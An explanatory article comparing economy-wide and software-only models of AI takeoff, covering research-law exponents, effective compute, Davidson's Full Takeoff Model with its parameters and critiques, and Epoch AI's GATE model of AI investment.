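# Economy-wide and software-only models of AI takeoff: how they work and why their predicted durations differ

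## What takeoff models measure and what the two kinds leave out

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful to far beyond human ability. Its pace depends on how much AI helps build its own successors. Takeoff models are systems of equations that estimate how long this period lasts. Most of the equations come from growth economics, which studies how research effort turns into better technology. Economy-wide models simulate AI software research together with chip research, investment and economic output. Software-only models hold computing power fixed and simulate AI improving its own algorithms.

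Both kinds of model build on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that this argument tacitly assumes repetition, with the second machine designing a third, the third a fourth, and so on. But Good gave no rate of improvement. If each machine is only slightly better than the last and takes longer to design, the chain can continue indefinitely without an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rejects Good's "unquestionably" on these grounds.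 Ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, or the work may stall because it needs an input that the machines cannot supply.

The length of a takeoff matters because responding to it takes time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then spreads by itself, but people must manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Chan and colleagues also expect humans who no longer do AI research to lose the expertise needed to catch AI's mistakes, and they worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Ord adds that a fast takeoff widens the gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind. None of this is certain, and Chan and colleagues grant that AI could also speed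 up safety research. But the automation of AI research has begun. They cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of the company's research and development done by AI with at most broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A takeoff duration is the calendar time between two levels of AI ability, so it is only meaningful if both levels are specified. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy introduced the Full Takeoff Model, an economy-wide model of software, chips and output. Davidson measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. Davidson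 concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A figure of 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the transformation could be well under way.

Software-only models usually start much later, at full automation of AI research, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Some of them end when progress reaches a certain pace, rather than when AI reaches a certain level of ability. Chan and colleagues, for instance, calculate how long it takes after full automation until software improves ten times as fast as it does today. Their interval begins after much of Davidson's is over.

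### Effective compute

To put AI systems on one scale, most of these models use effective compute, the physical computation that goes into a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Physical computation is itself a product of money and chips, so

effective compute = S × H × spending

where S is software efficiency, the useful AI work that one unit of computation yields, and H is hardware efficiency, the computation that a dollar buys.

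Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run, the computation that produces a new model, at a time when a dollar buys 10^18 calculations. The run uses 10^26 calculations, and if S is 1 for that year's algorithms, effective compute is also 10^26. Two years later, the company spends three times as much, a dollar buys twice as many calculations, and better algorithms get five times as much out of each calculation. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 3 × 2 × 5 = 30, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

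Because the three factors multiply, their growth in orders of magnitude adds up. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's framework, estimates that the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year over the preceding decade. Spending contributed 0.5 of that, cheaper computation 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. If getting from one level of ability to another takes four orders of magnitude, it would take four years at this pace. A takeoff model mostly calculates how the pace changes along the way.

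S is hard to reduce to a single number. Better software can let a model use less computation to train or run, or let it do new things, and Chan and colleagues find it unclear how to weigh these improvements against one another. S and computation are also not fully separate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some past "software" progress may therefore have depended on growing computing power, which would be a problem for a model that holds computing power fixed but assumes that software progress continues.

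### The research law

How fast does S grow? Most of the models answer with some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

The left side, dS/dt, is the rate at which software efficiency rises. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of human or AI researchers at work. The constant a converts effort into progress and sets the units.

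The exponent λ represents the penalty for researchers working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The equation applies the same λ whether the workforce grows from a hundred to two hundred or from a billion to two billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes that extrapolation, because research can be split into only a limited number of useful pieces that people can work on at once.

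The exponent β represents diminishing returns. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, a · R^λ · S^(−β), so if β is positive, the same effort produces less growth as S rises. With β = 1, a staff that raised S by 40% a year raises it by 20% a year after S has doubled. Steady growth then requires a growing number of researchers. Economists call such a model semi-endogenous because progress comes from research inside the model, but the growing supply of researchers has to come from outside. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

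Ord writes that if AI does all the research, the research workforce equals the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling S therefore doubles R. This multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which exponent is larger. Researchers usually compare them using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to software research, which is the number of times S doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

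Take λ = 0.6, let the first doubling of S last twelve months, and vary β:

| β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

In the top row, AI keeps improving itself forever but progress still slows down, which is the case that Good overlooked. The middle row is ordinary exponential growth. In the bottom row, the doublings shorten fast enough that S would double infinitely many times, and so reach infinity, in about 93 months (just under eight years). Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The claim is only that the curve might fit for a while, before some physical or practical limit takes over.

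An r above 1 does not guarantee a fast takeoff, since the first four doublings in the bottom row still take more than three years. Progress speeds up whenever r is above 1, but how sharply depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. (A λ above 1 means there is no parallel penalty, since doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace.) With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. Halving both exponents leaves r at about 1.4, but the same speed-up then takes about 32 months.

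The notation differs between papers. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on S after automation, 1 + λ − β. This makes r 1.2 in the bottom row, where most others would write 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues use the equivalent sum of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The threshold for acceleration is 1 in all three versions.

### Inputs that only partly replace each other

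So far R has stood for researchers alone. But AI research also uses experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, and for some time it will include tasks that only humans can do. A million extra AI researchers would add little if they all had to share the same chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another.

In a simple example, research draws equally on AI labour and experiment compute, both start at 1, and only the labour increases. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, output is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. A hundred times the labour then gives 10 times the output, and ten thousand times the labour gives 100 times. Fixed compute slows the growth of output, but enough labour can still raise output to any level. At σ = 0.5, a hundred times the labour gives only 1.98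 times the output, and no amount of labour gives more than 2 times. Any σ below 1 creates such a ceiling, and its height depends on the amount of the scarce input.

The ceiling on output can rise as AI automates more tasks. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report applies the same mathematics to tasks, with σ at about two thirds. If AI automates half of all tasks, human workers can move to the other half, and output doubles. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half could multiply output by up to another four, so the total gain is between 2 and 8 times. With three quarters of tasks automated, the range is roughly 4 to 60 times. A bottleneck that looks severe at one stage of automation may therefore matter much less at the next, so its effect depends heavily on how quickly automation proceeds.

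### The feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three loops through which AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. In the chip design loop (which they call chip technology), AI designs better chips, and the extra computation per dollar yields more capable AI and more copies of it. Factories need many months to adopt the new designs and produce a stock of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips, which run more AI. A new factory takes years to build.

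In a fourth loop, AI that automates tasks raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with the technological ones. In their model, growth becomes explosive if all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

Software-only models, such as the one Davidson and Thomas Houlden built in 2025, include only the first loop. Economy-wide models include several, though which ones varies by model. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI speeds up software research, chip research and output, and output feeds back into spending on chips. *GATE* (2025) models how much an economy invests in AI, how that investment becomes effective compute, and how the compute is used to automate work.

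### More loops, longer takeoffs

A software-only model resembles an economy-wide one with most of its feedback loops turned off. This leaves out much of the past decade's growth. In the slides' figures, spending and cheaper computation contributed 0.6 of the order of magnitude gained each year, and a software-only model sets both contributions to zero.

If two models have the same software equations and starting point, but only one lets the other loops run, computing power grows in that model. The added computing power runs more AI researchers and more experiments, so S rises at least as fast at every moment as it does in the other model and reaches any given level no later. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make the same point about chip design, where adding the loop can only make progress faster. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), they also add up the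 r values of the separate loops, so several weak loops can produce an acceleration that none could produce alone. The argument assumes that the extra loops take nothing away from software research, so it could fail if an economy moved its best engineers from algorithms to factories.

Economy-wide models often predict longer takeoffs than software-only models, although one would therefore expect shorter ones. The Full Takeoff Model's median is about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of more than twelve, while Chan and colleagues calculate 17 months from software alone. Part of that gap arises because the two models measure intervals that barely overlap. Davidson's guess for the later interval, from AI that matches human professionals at practically all cognitive tasks to AI that far surpasses them, is under a year.

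Different start and end points do not explain every gap between predictions, though. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues run a simulation that starts with software research fully automated, adds 5% automation in other sectors and reaches a singularity, where the equations give infinity, within six years. In Chan and colleagues' model, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the series reaches infinity in about 19 months. Both calculations start with fully automated software research and end at infinity, yet the six-year figure, from the model with more feedback loops, is several times as long. The extra loops cannot have caused the delay, so the models must differ in how they treat software itself.

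## The Full Takeoff Model: software, chips and output simulated together

The Full Takeoff Model recalculates software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending on training at every time step. Davidson built it on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, *Biological Anchors* (Bio Anchors). Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. In her forecast, better algorithms lower this requirement at a steady rate, while cheaper chips and larger budgets make training runs bigger. Human-level AI arrives when the largest run meets the requirement.

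Nothing in Bio Anchors speeds up when AI becomes useful. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), describes two main changes from that model. In the Full Takeoff Model, algorithms and chips improve in response to research spending, and AI does part of the research well before it reaches human level. Together with larger assumed budgets, these changes move the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, even though both forecasts use the same estimates of the computation required. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the model's parameters. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* counts sixteen main parameters and fifty others.

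Davidson defines human-level AI, which he calls AGI, as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Cognitive tasks include every part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a leak but not the physical labour of repairing it.

### One time step

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks once the largest training run so far reaches the equivalent of 10^32 calculations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 10^36. The model interpolates between these points, and AI can perform half of all tasks at roughly 10^33.7.

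In the model, a task is automated only when AI can perform it and the world has enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does that work. The model therefore also tracks the world's total computing power, though a shortage rarely delays automation, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Davidson's best guesses imply that by the time anyone can train human-level AI, there will be enough chips to run about 10 trillion copies.

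Automation then increases software research, chip research and the output of the whole economy. People still do the remaining tasks, and their numbers and budgets grow along paths that Davidson sets in advance. The effects of this growth and of automation multiply, so if larger budgets double the human input to chip research and automation doubles the result, the total input is four times as large.

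The research law from the previous section turns these inputs into new values of S and H. Economic output affects the third factor, spending. If automation lifts annual growth in world output from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. Multiplying S, H and spending gives the size of the next run, which determines how many more tasks AI can do, and the cycle starts again.

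Davidson assumes that research tasks are slightly easier to automate than tasks in the wider economy, because there is plenty of code to learn from, little of the work is physical, and AI companies face fewer regulatory and commercial barriers when they use AI themselves. When AI can automate 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already be able to automate 40% of research tasks. In his post, he estimates that automating 20% of AI research would make it about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast.

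### How much automation adds

The gain from automating tasks comes from a standard formula in growth economics. Give every task the same importance, and let y be the amount of work that goes into a task. Total output is then

Y = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where ρ determines how badly the scarcest tasks hold up the rest. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 corresponds to the σ of two thirds from the previous section, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

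In the earlier example, AI automates half of all tasks and output grows between 2 and 8 times. If people start with one unit of work in every task, output Y is 1. After automation, they can put two units into each remaining task. If AI does ten times as much per task as people do, each automated task gets 20 units, and output is (½ · 20^−0.5 + ½ · 2^−0.5)^−2, or about 4.6. With unlimited AI, the first term inside the brackets falls to zero and output reaches its maximum of 8. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most the cube of that number.

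| Share of tasks automated | AI matches human work per task | AI does ten times as much | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times the output | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 | 1,000 |

The table leaves out machines and buildings. The Full Takeoff Model reserves a fixed fraction of tasks for this physical capital, and neither people nor AI can do them. Even with all cognitive tasks automated and an unlimited supply of AI, output can rise only about sixfold until the economy builds more capital. For chip research, which also needs laboratories and equipment, the ceiling is about a hundredfold. Davidson calls these numbers a wild guess, and a footnote in his full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a ceiling on output of about fourfold instead.

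In software research, experiment compute takes the place of capital. It can become a bottleneck too, but the economy keeps making more and better chips, so the limit rises during the takeoff.

### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36, but he considers anything from about one to eight plausible. Nobody can measure the gap yet, so he estimates it from several kinds of indirect evidence.

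The total distance to human-level AI limits how large the compute gap can be between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and human-level AI. Davidson believed in 2023 that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would still not be enough to perform 20% of tasks. If human-level AI takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap is then less than nine orders of magnitude.

Evidence from language models suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses from the difference in their abilities that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap. This would take 300 × 300 = 90,000 times the effective compute, or almost 10^5. Extrapolated test scores also suggest that future language models will solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training than others. Davidson expects real jobs to differ more than these benchmarks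 do.

The gap could be even larger if some tasks need a different kind of training. An AI might learn to do 20% of tasks from exercises that take seconds, but need exercises that take months to learn the rest. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds, and the compute needed for training could rise by a similar factor.

Comparisons of human brains suggest a much smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. If this relationship held over a much wider range, which Davidson admits is a heroic assumption, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large usually gets ten times as much training data, so its training takes a hundred times the computation, or two orders of magnitude. The way people organise work also suggests a small gap. Most jobs are bundles of connected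 tasks designed for one person, and giving a fifth of those tasks to a machine takes a lot of reorganisation. AI that could take over part of a job without this effort might be nearly good enough to take over all of it.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft objects to how Davidson combines this evidence. The reviewer argues that the gap should run from the tasks easiest for AI to those hardest for AI. Comparing small and large brains mostly reveals which tasks are hard for humans, and AI's difficulties follow a different pattern, so such comparisons can only give a minimum for the gap. When several pieces of evidence each give a minimum, the reviewer argues for using the largest rather than an average. Separate sources of difficulty may also add up. If the hardest language tasks need four orders of magnitude more training than the easiest, and tasks that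 AI learns by trial and error need another four, the gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude.

Davidson argues against a gap much above five orders of magnitude because it fits badly with how quickly ability rises with brain size in humans and chimpanzees. But he concedes in his post that these comparisons put intelligence on a single scale and ignore AI's uneven strengths. They are therefore weak evidence for an upper limit, and a gap of four orders of magnitude looks low. A wider gap would mean a longer takeoff.

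A wider gap would also mean an earlier takeoff, if the requirement for human-level AI stays at 10^36. AI would reach the 20% mark sooner and have more time to speed up the research that leads to full automation. When Davidson varies the gap in this way, narrowing it enough to shorten the takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

### Waking up to AI

In 2023, the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI software and chips. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and half of it paid for labour, so Davidson thought that AI could add about $10 trillion a year once it could readily automate 20% of tasks. He expected investment to jump when companies and governments realised how valuable AI could be. He calls this moment "wake-up". In the model, it happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, although he gives the figure as 3% in one footnote.

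After wake-up, human input to software research grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and human and capital input to chip research grows by 17% instead of 4%. Before counting any help from AI, the factors that make up effective compute then grow as follows:

| Factor | Growth after wake-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run | About threefold a year, up to a cap | A guess, given how small the share was |
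| World spending on AI chips | Doubles every 3 years | Chip industry revenue, the time it takes to build factories, wartime munitions production |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster | Past returns to chip research |
| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | Past returns to software research |

In the model, each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles computation per dollar about five times. But cumulative spending includes all the money from earlier years, so it responds slowly to a larger budget. When growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year. Software research yields only about 1.25 doublings for each doubling of cumulative spending, but cumulative software spending was already growing fast.

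Davidson adds these rates up to about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. The pace drops to about 0.4 when the largest run has taken as many of the world's chips as it can. (The first figure doesn't quite fit the table. He gives the growth of the chip share both as threefold a year and as a continuous rate of 72%, which is only about twofold, and the total matches the lower rate.)

Wake-up depends on an early level of automation, and a single curve sets the requirements for all levels. If someone decides that the hardest tasks are harder than they thought, and raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 while leaving the 20% mark at 10^32, the requirement for automating 5% of tasks falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, and wake-up comes more than two years earlier. This is a side effect of how the curve works, since there is no obvious reason why easy tasks should become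 easier when the hardest ones become harder.

### From eight years to three

Davidson first estimates how long the crossing would take without any automation. Using a larger share of the world's chips covers about one of the four orders of magnitude, and the other three take roughly eight years at about 0.4 a year. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, the crossing would take two or three years, because using more of the world's chips would quickly cover half of it.

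The full simulation of human investment, still without help from AI, gives about twelve years. It includes frictions that the simple calculation leaves out, such as the parallel penalty and the delay between designing a better chip and producing it.

AI automation then reduces the twelve years to about five. Davidson explains the size of this effect with a simple calculation. Let x be the share of the gap that remains, and suppose that progress without automation has a constant speed of 1. Crossing the last 80% of the gap then takes 0.8 units of time. Now suppose automation raises the speed to 1/x. Progress is then twice as fast when half the gap remains and ten times as fast when a tenth remains, and crossing the same distance takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units. That is 2.5 times as fast, about the same speedup as in the full simulation.

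These results use Davidson's best guess for every parameter. To account for his uncertainty, he also ran the simulation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from ranges he considers plausible (a Monte Carlo analysis). He redrew most of the parameters whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which seemed false at the time. This removed many combinations of a wide gap and a low requirement for human-level AI. The median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the median takeoff fell to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that research is much easier to automate than other work reduced the median takeoff to about three years.

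| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Tasks in software and chip research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Whole economy, if human-level AI takes about 10^31 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own forecast, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own forecast, software and chip research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

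Takeoff is slower for research tasks than for the whole economy, even though research tasks are easier to automate. This is because the research takeoff is measured from an earlier point, when AI has hardly begun to help with research. By the time AI can automate 20% of the whole economy, it may already do most AI research, so the remaining automation follows quickly.

Takeoffs of less than a year mostly come from simulations in which the gap is small and the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips. A developer can then cross most of the gap just by buying or renting more chips. In the third row of the table, human-level AI needs less computation, which limits the size of the gap and leaves more room to scale up quickly in this way.

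The simulated durations cover only runs in which full automation arrives by 2100. At least a tenth of the main simulations don't reach it by then and are left out of the table. These are likely to include some of the slowest takeoffs, so the 90th percentile understates how long takeoff could last. Davidson's own forecast is wider at both ends. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of less than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. Otherwise, he expects practical delays to make takeoff about 30% longer than in the simulations.

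Growth in the simulations speeds up most towards the end. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.4 years for software and 8.4 years for world output. One year before, the medians are 0.2 years for software and 0.7 years for world output. Davidson thinks the simulated output growth is too fast because the model has no delays in putting AI to use.

### After human-level AI

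Davidson estimates that going from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks) would take less than a year. His estimate rests mainly on the number of AI researchers that a company could run. Astral Codex Ten reproduces his rough calculation. About 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, so one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. The calculation assumes that this rises a hundredfold, to 4 million, by the time human-level AI arrives. A company that spent four months training the AI with 10^32 calculations could use a tenth of that computing power to run 100 million copies. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives about two weeks for one doubling, while Davidson's own figure is about one month.

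This division assumes no parallel penalty. The 100 million AI researchers outnumber the 20,000 people by 5,000 to one, but with λ = 0.7, the value in the model's best-guess settings, together they do research only about 390 times as fast. The first doubling then takes about six months. AI researchers don't sleep and might think much faster than people, which would shorten the doubling. Superintelligence within a year is plausible on these numbers, but it depends heavily on how well research divides among so many workers.

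Davidson lists other ways the estimate could fail. Software might have become much harder to improve by then, or researchers might have to wait for experiments and months-long training runs. If human-level AI needed less than 10^28 calculations, it might arrive before there were enough chips to run a large AI workforce. He thinks there is about a 65% chance that software progress would speed up for a time on a roughly fixed stock of chips, the case that software-only models represent.

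### Delays, jumps and missing inputs

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it can. In reality, companies have to reorganise, workers may resist and regulators may step in. Davidson's post therefore distinguishes the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. He expects about three years from AI that could do 20% of tasks to AI that could do them all, but about ten years from AI that actually does 20% of them to AI that does more than 95%, if it stays under human control.

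Davidson has two replies to the objection that the model needs such delays. He expects them to be short in AI research and chip production, which don't involve the public and drive most of the acceleration. His definition of the 20% mark also allows for some delay, since AI reaches that mark only when organisations could adopt it within a year. AI that would need more than a year of reorganisation doesn't count, so the 20% mark comes later and the gap is narrower.

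The reviewer doubts that a narrower gap can stand in for delays. Growth can accelerate without limit only if the time between an invention and its use shrinks towards zero. If deploying a new system always takes at least a few months, growth must eventually stop accelerating, however narrow the gap. The reviewer asked Davidson either to argue that delays will vanish as AI improves or to build them into the model. The objection applies mostly to the last and steepest part of the takeoff, because a delay of a few months makes little difference while software still takes two years to double.

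The reviewer also thinks the model makes progress too smooth. A new method, such as chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can let AI do things that no efficiency gain would have predicted. The reviewer would not have been surprised if a few more such tricks had led to human-level AI within years. Davidson thinks there is about a 6% chance of a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The two also disagree about whether software and computing power simply multiply. The reviewer cites experiments in which the advantage of transformers over an older design, the LSTM, grew with the size of the training run. Treating this advantage as constant would underestimate it by a factor of about 150 over the twelve orders of magnitude from the runs of the time to 10^36.

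Giving a trained model more time to think can partly replace a larger training run. When OpenAI had a model generate 100 solutions to a mathematical problem and choose the best, performance improved as much as it would have with a model 30 times larger. The reviewer wanted the Full Takeoff Model to include this trade-off in its default settings. Davidson agrees that it matters, and finds that including it brings full automation forward by about five years.

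Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023)* argues for longer forecasts. Its claim that language models lack the abstract reasoning to automate most jobs has become outdated as the models have improved. Its criticism that Davidson's model has no variable for training data holds up better. Without one, the model can't represent a shortage of good examples or a flood of poor AI-generated text. Davidson acknowledges the omission and thinks it could change the result in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can produce the data they need.

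Kannegieter also wants a heavier parallel penalty, because rival companies and countries keep their results secret and duplicate one another's work. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 moves full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess scenario. This is a drastic change, since doubling the number of researchers would then speed up research by only 7%, compared with 62%. The model applies the same penalty to AI assistance as to extra researchers, but one reader, in the discussion below the review, questioned whether it should apply to AI assistants at all. If AI does half of each researcher's work, the same number of researchers work twice as fast, and there are no extra people to coordinate.

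### Later data and the investment problem

The reviewer suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and checking its predictions for the following decade. Progress since 2023 has provided another test. Davidson's settings put full automation around 2040, but according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and updating the model for this gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The assumption taken from Bio Anchors, that AI becomes more capable as effective compute grows, has held up better than his assumed growth rates. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom.

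A separate rerun, *Takeoff speeds update*, also moves full automation of the economy from around 2040 to about 2030, because of faster progress in recent years. The durations change much less. The rerun's "crunch time", which begins at wake-up and so before Davidson's 20% mark, lasts two to three years with the new inputs and four years with the old ones. Superintelligence then takes another one to two years, somewhat longer than Davidson guessed, and most of the growth in ability comes after AI can automate the whole economy.

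The Full Takeoff Model assumes how investment will grow but doesn't explain why. New data can correct the assumption. Davidson guessed that wake-up would come around 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already considered this much too late, and doubted that there would be one such moment, since investors were becoming interested gradually. The model doesn't compare the cost of a training run with what the resulting AI could earn, so investment follows the path Davidson set whether or not investors would make a profit. He concedes this and calls the investment rules "hacky assumptions". Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, considers GATE better on this point, because it models how the money that AI earns pays for more chip factories.

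## GATE: an economy that chooses how much to invest in AI

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, replaces Davidson's preset path for AI spending with one that the model calculates. Its simulations start in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion and move forward a year at a time. Each year, spending on chips and research adds to the world's effective compute. Some of that compute trains AI that can do more tasks, and the rest runs the AI that does them. The automated work raises output, which funds the next year's investment.

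### The planner

Economists often simplify a model by imagining a social planner, a single decision-maker who runs the whole economy for the benefit of the people in it. GATE's planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, AI chips, chip research and software research. It also divides computing power between training and running AI. Its goal is to make the total value of consumption, now and in the future, as high as possible. The value of one person's consumption in one year is

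u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

where η determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the default of 1.45, each doubling of consumption is worth 27% less than the doubling before it. The planner also discounts future consumption by 5% a year.

The model is too complex to solve for the best plan with algebra, so a computer starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts each year's decisions to raise the total value, a method called gradient descent. The plan covers about 160 years, but the reported results include only the first 80.

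Unlike Davidson's investors, who must first recognize AI's potential, GATE's planner knows from the start how much compute each level of automation takes and what the automation will be worth, so it can invest years before AI generates any revenue. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, point out in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and that AI would capture much of that value after full automation. They argue that this could justify huge investments just to make full automation arrive sooner.

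### Better algorithms and better chips

Software efficiency grows at the rate

(dS/dt)/S = θ · I^λ · S^(−β) · (log S_max − log S)/(log S_max − log S_0)

where I is annual spending on software research and θ is a constant that fits the equation to recent progress. The part before the fraction is the research law from the first section, with money in place of researchers. (The *GATE* paper writes φ for β.) The fraction represents a ceiling. It starts at 1 and falls to zero as S approaches its maximum, which by default is 10,000 times the 2025 level. Once algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, they have covered half the distance in orders of magnitude, and the ceiling halves their growth rate.

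Hardware efficiency follows the same law, with a ceiling 100,000 times above the 2025 level of 10^18 calculations a year per dollar. Epoch derives this ceiling from limits on the energy efficiency of silicon chips. The software ceiling is much more speculative. One estimate, based on comparing AI training with the computation a human brain does in 30 years, is that algorithms could improve by twelve orders of magnitude. Epoch uses four, mainly because algorithms improved by about that much in the decade after 2014 and seem more likely than not to do so again.

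Better software raises effective compute faster than better hardware does, because a new algorithm can run on every existing chip, while a new chip design improves only the chips made from then on. Suppose the world buys just enough chips each year to replace those that wear out. If S doubles, effective compute doubles immediately. If H doubles instead, only the replacement chips are better, so with GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year, effective compute is 26% higher after one year and 78% higher after five. An economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI considered this distinction critical and had not seen it in an earlier economic model.

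### The cost of building quickly

When everyone wants more chips at once, factories and their suppliers can't keep up, and each additional chip costs more. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost. Let x be the chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default settings, they cost

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1)/8

times the normal price of the whole stock. The 2 in the formula is an adjustment time of two years, roughly how long it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent of 4 is Epoch's guess at how steeply costs rise, and ordinary capital gets an exponent of only 2.

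If the existing chips would cost $100 billion at normal prices, expanding the stock costs:

| Chips added in a year | Normal price | Price with adjustment cost | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the stock | $30 billion | $69 billion | 2.3 times |
| 50% | $50 billion | $188 billion | 3.8 times |
| 100% | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10 times |
| 200% | $200 billion | $7.8 trillion | 39 times |

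In the first row, investment only replaces the chips that wear out. Doubling the number of new chips, from the third row to the fourth, raises the cost almost eightfold. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, is a real example of such a bottleneck. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes it as an increasingly binding constraint, with two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, making most of it.

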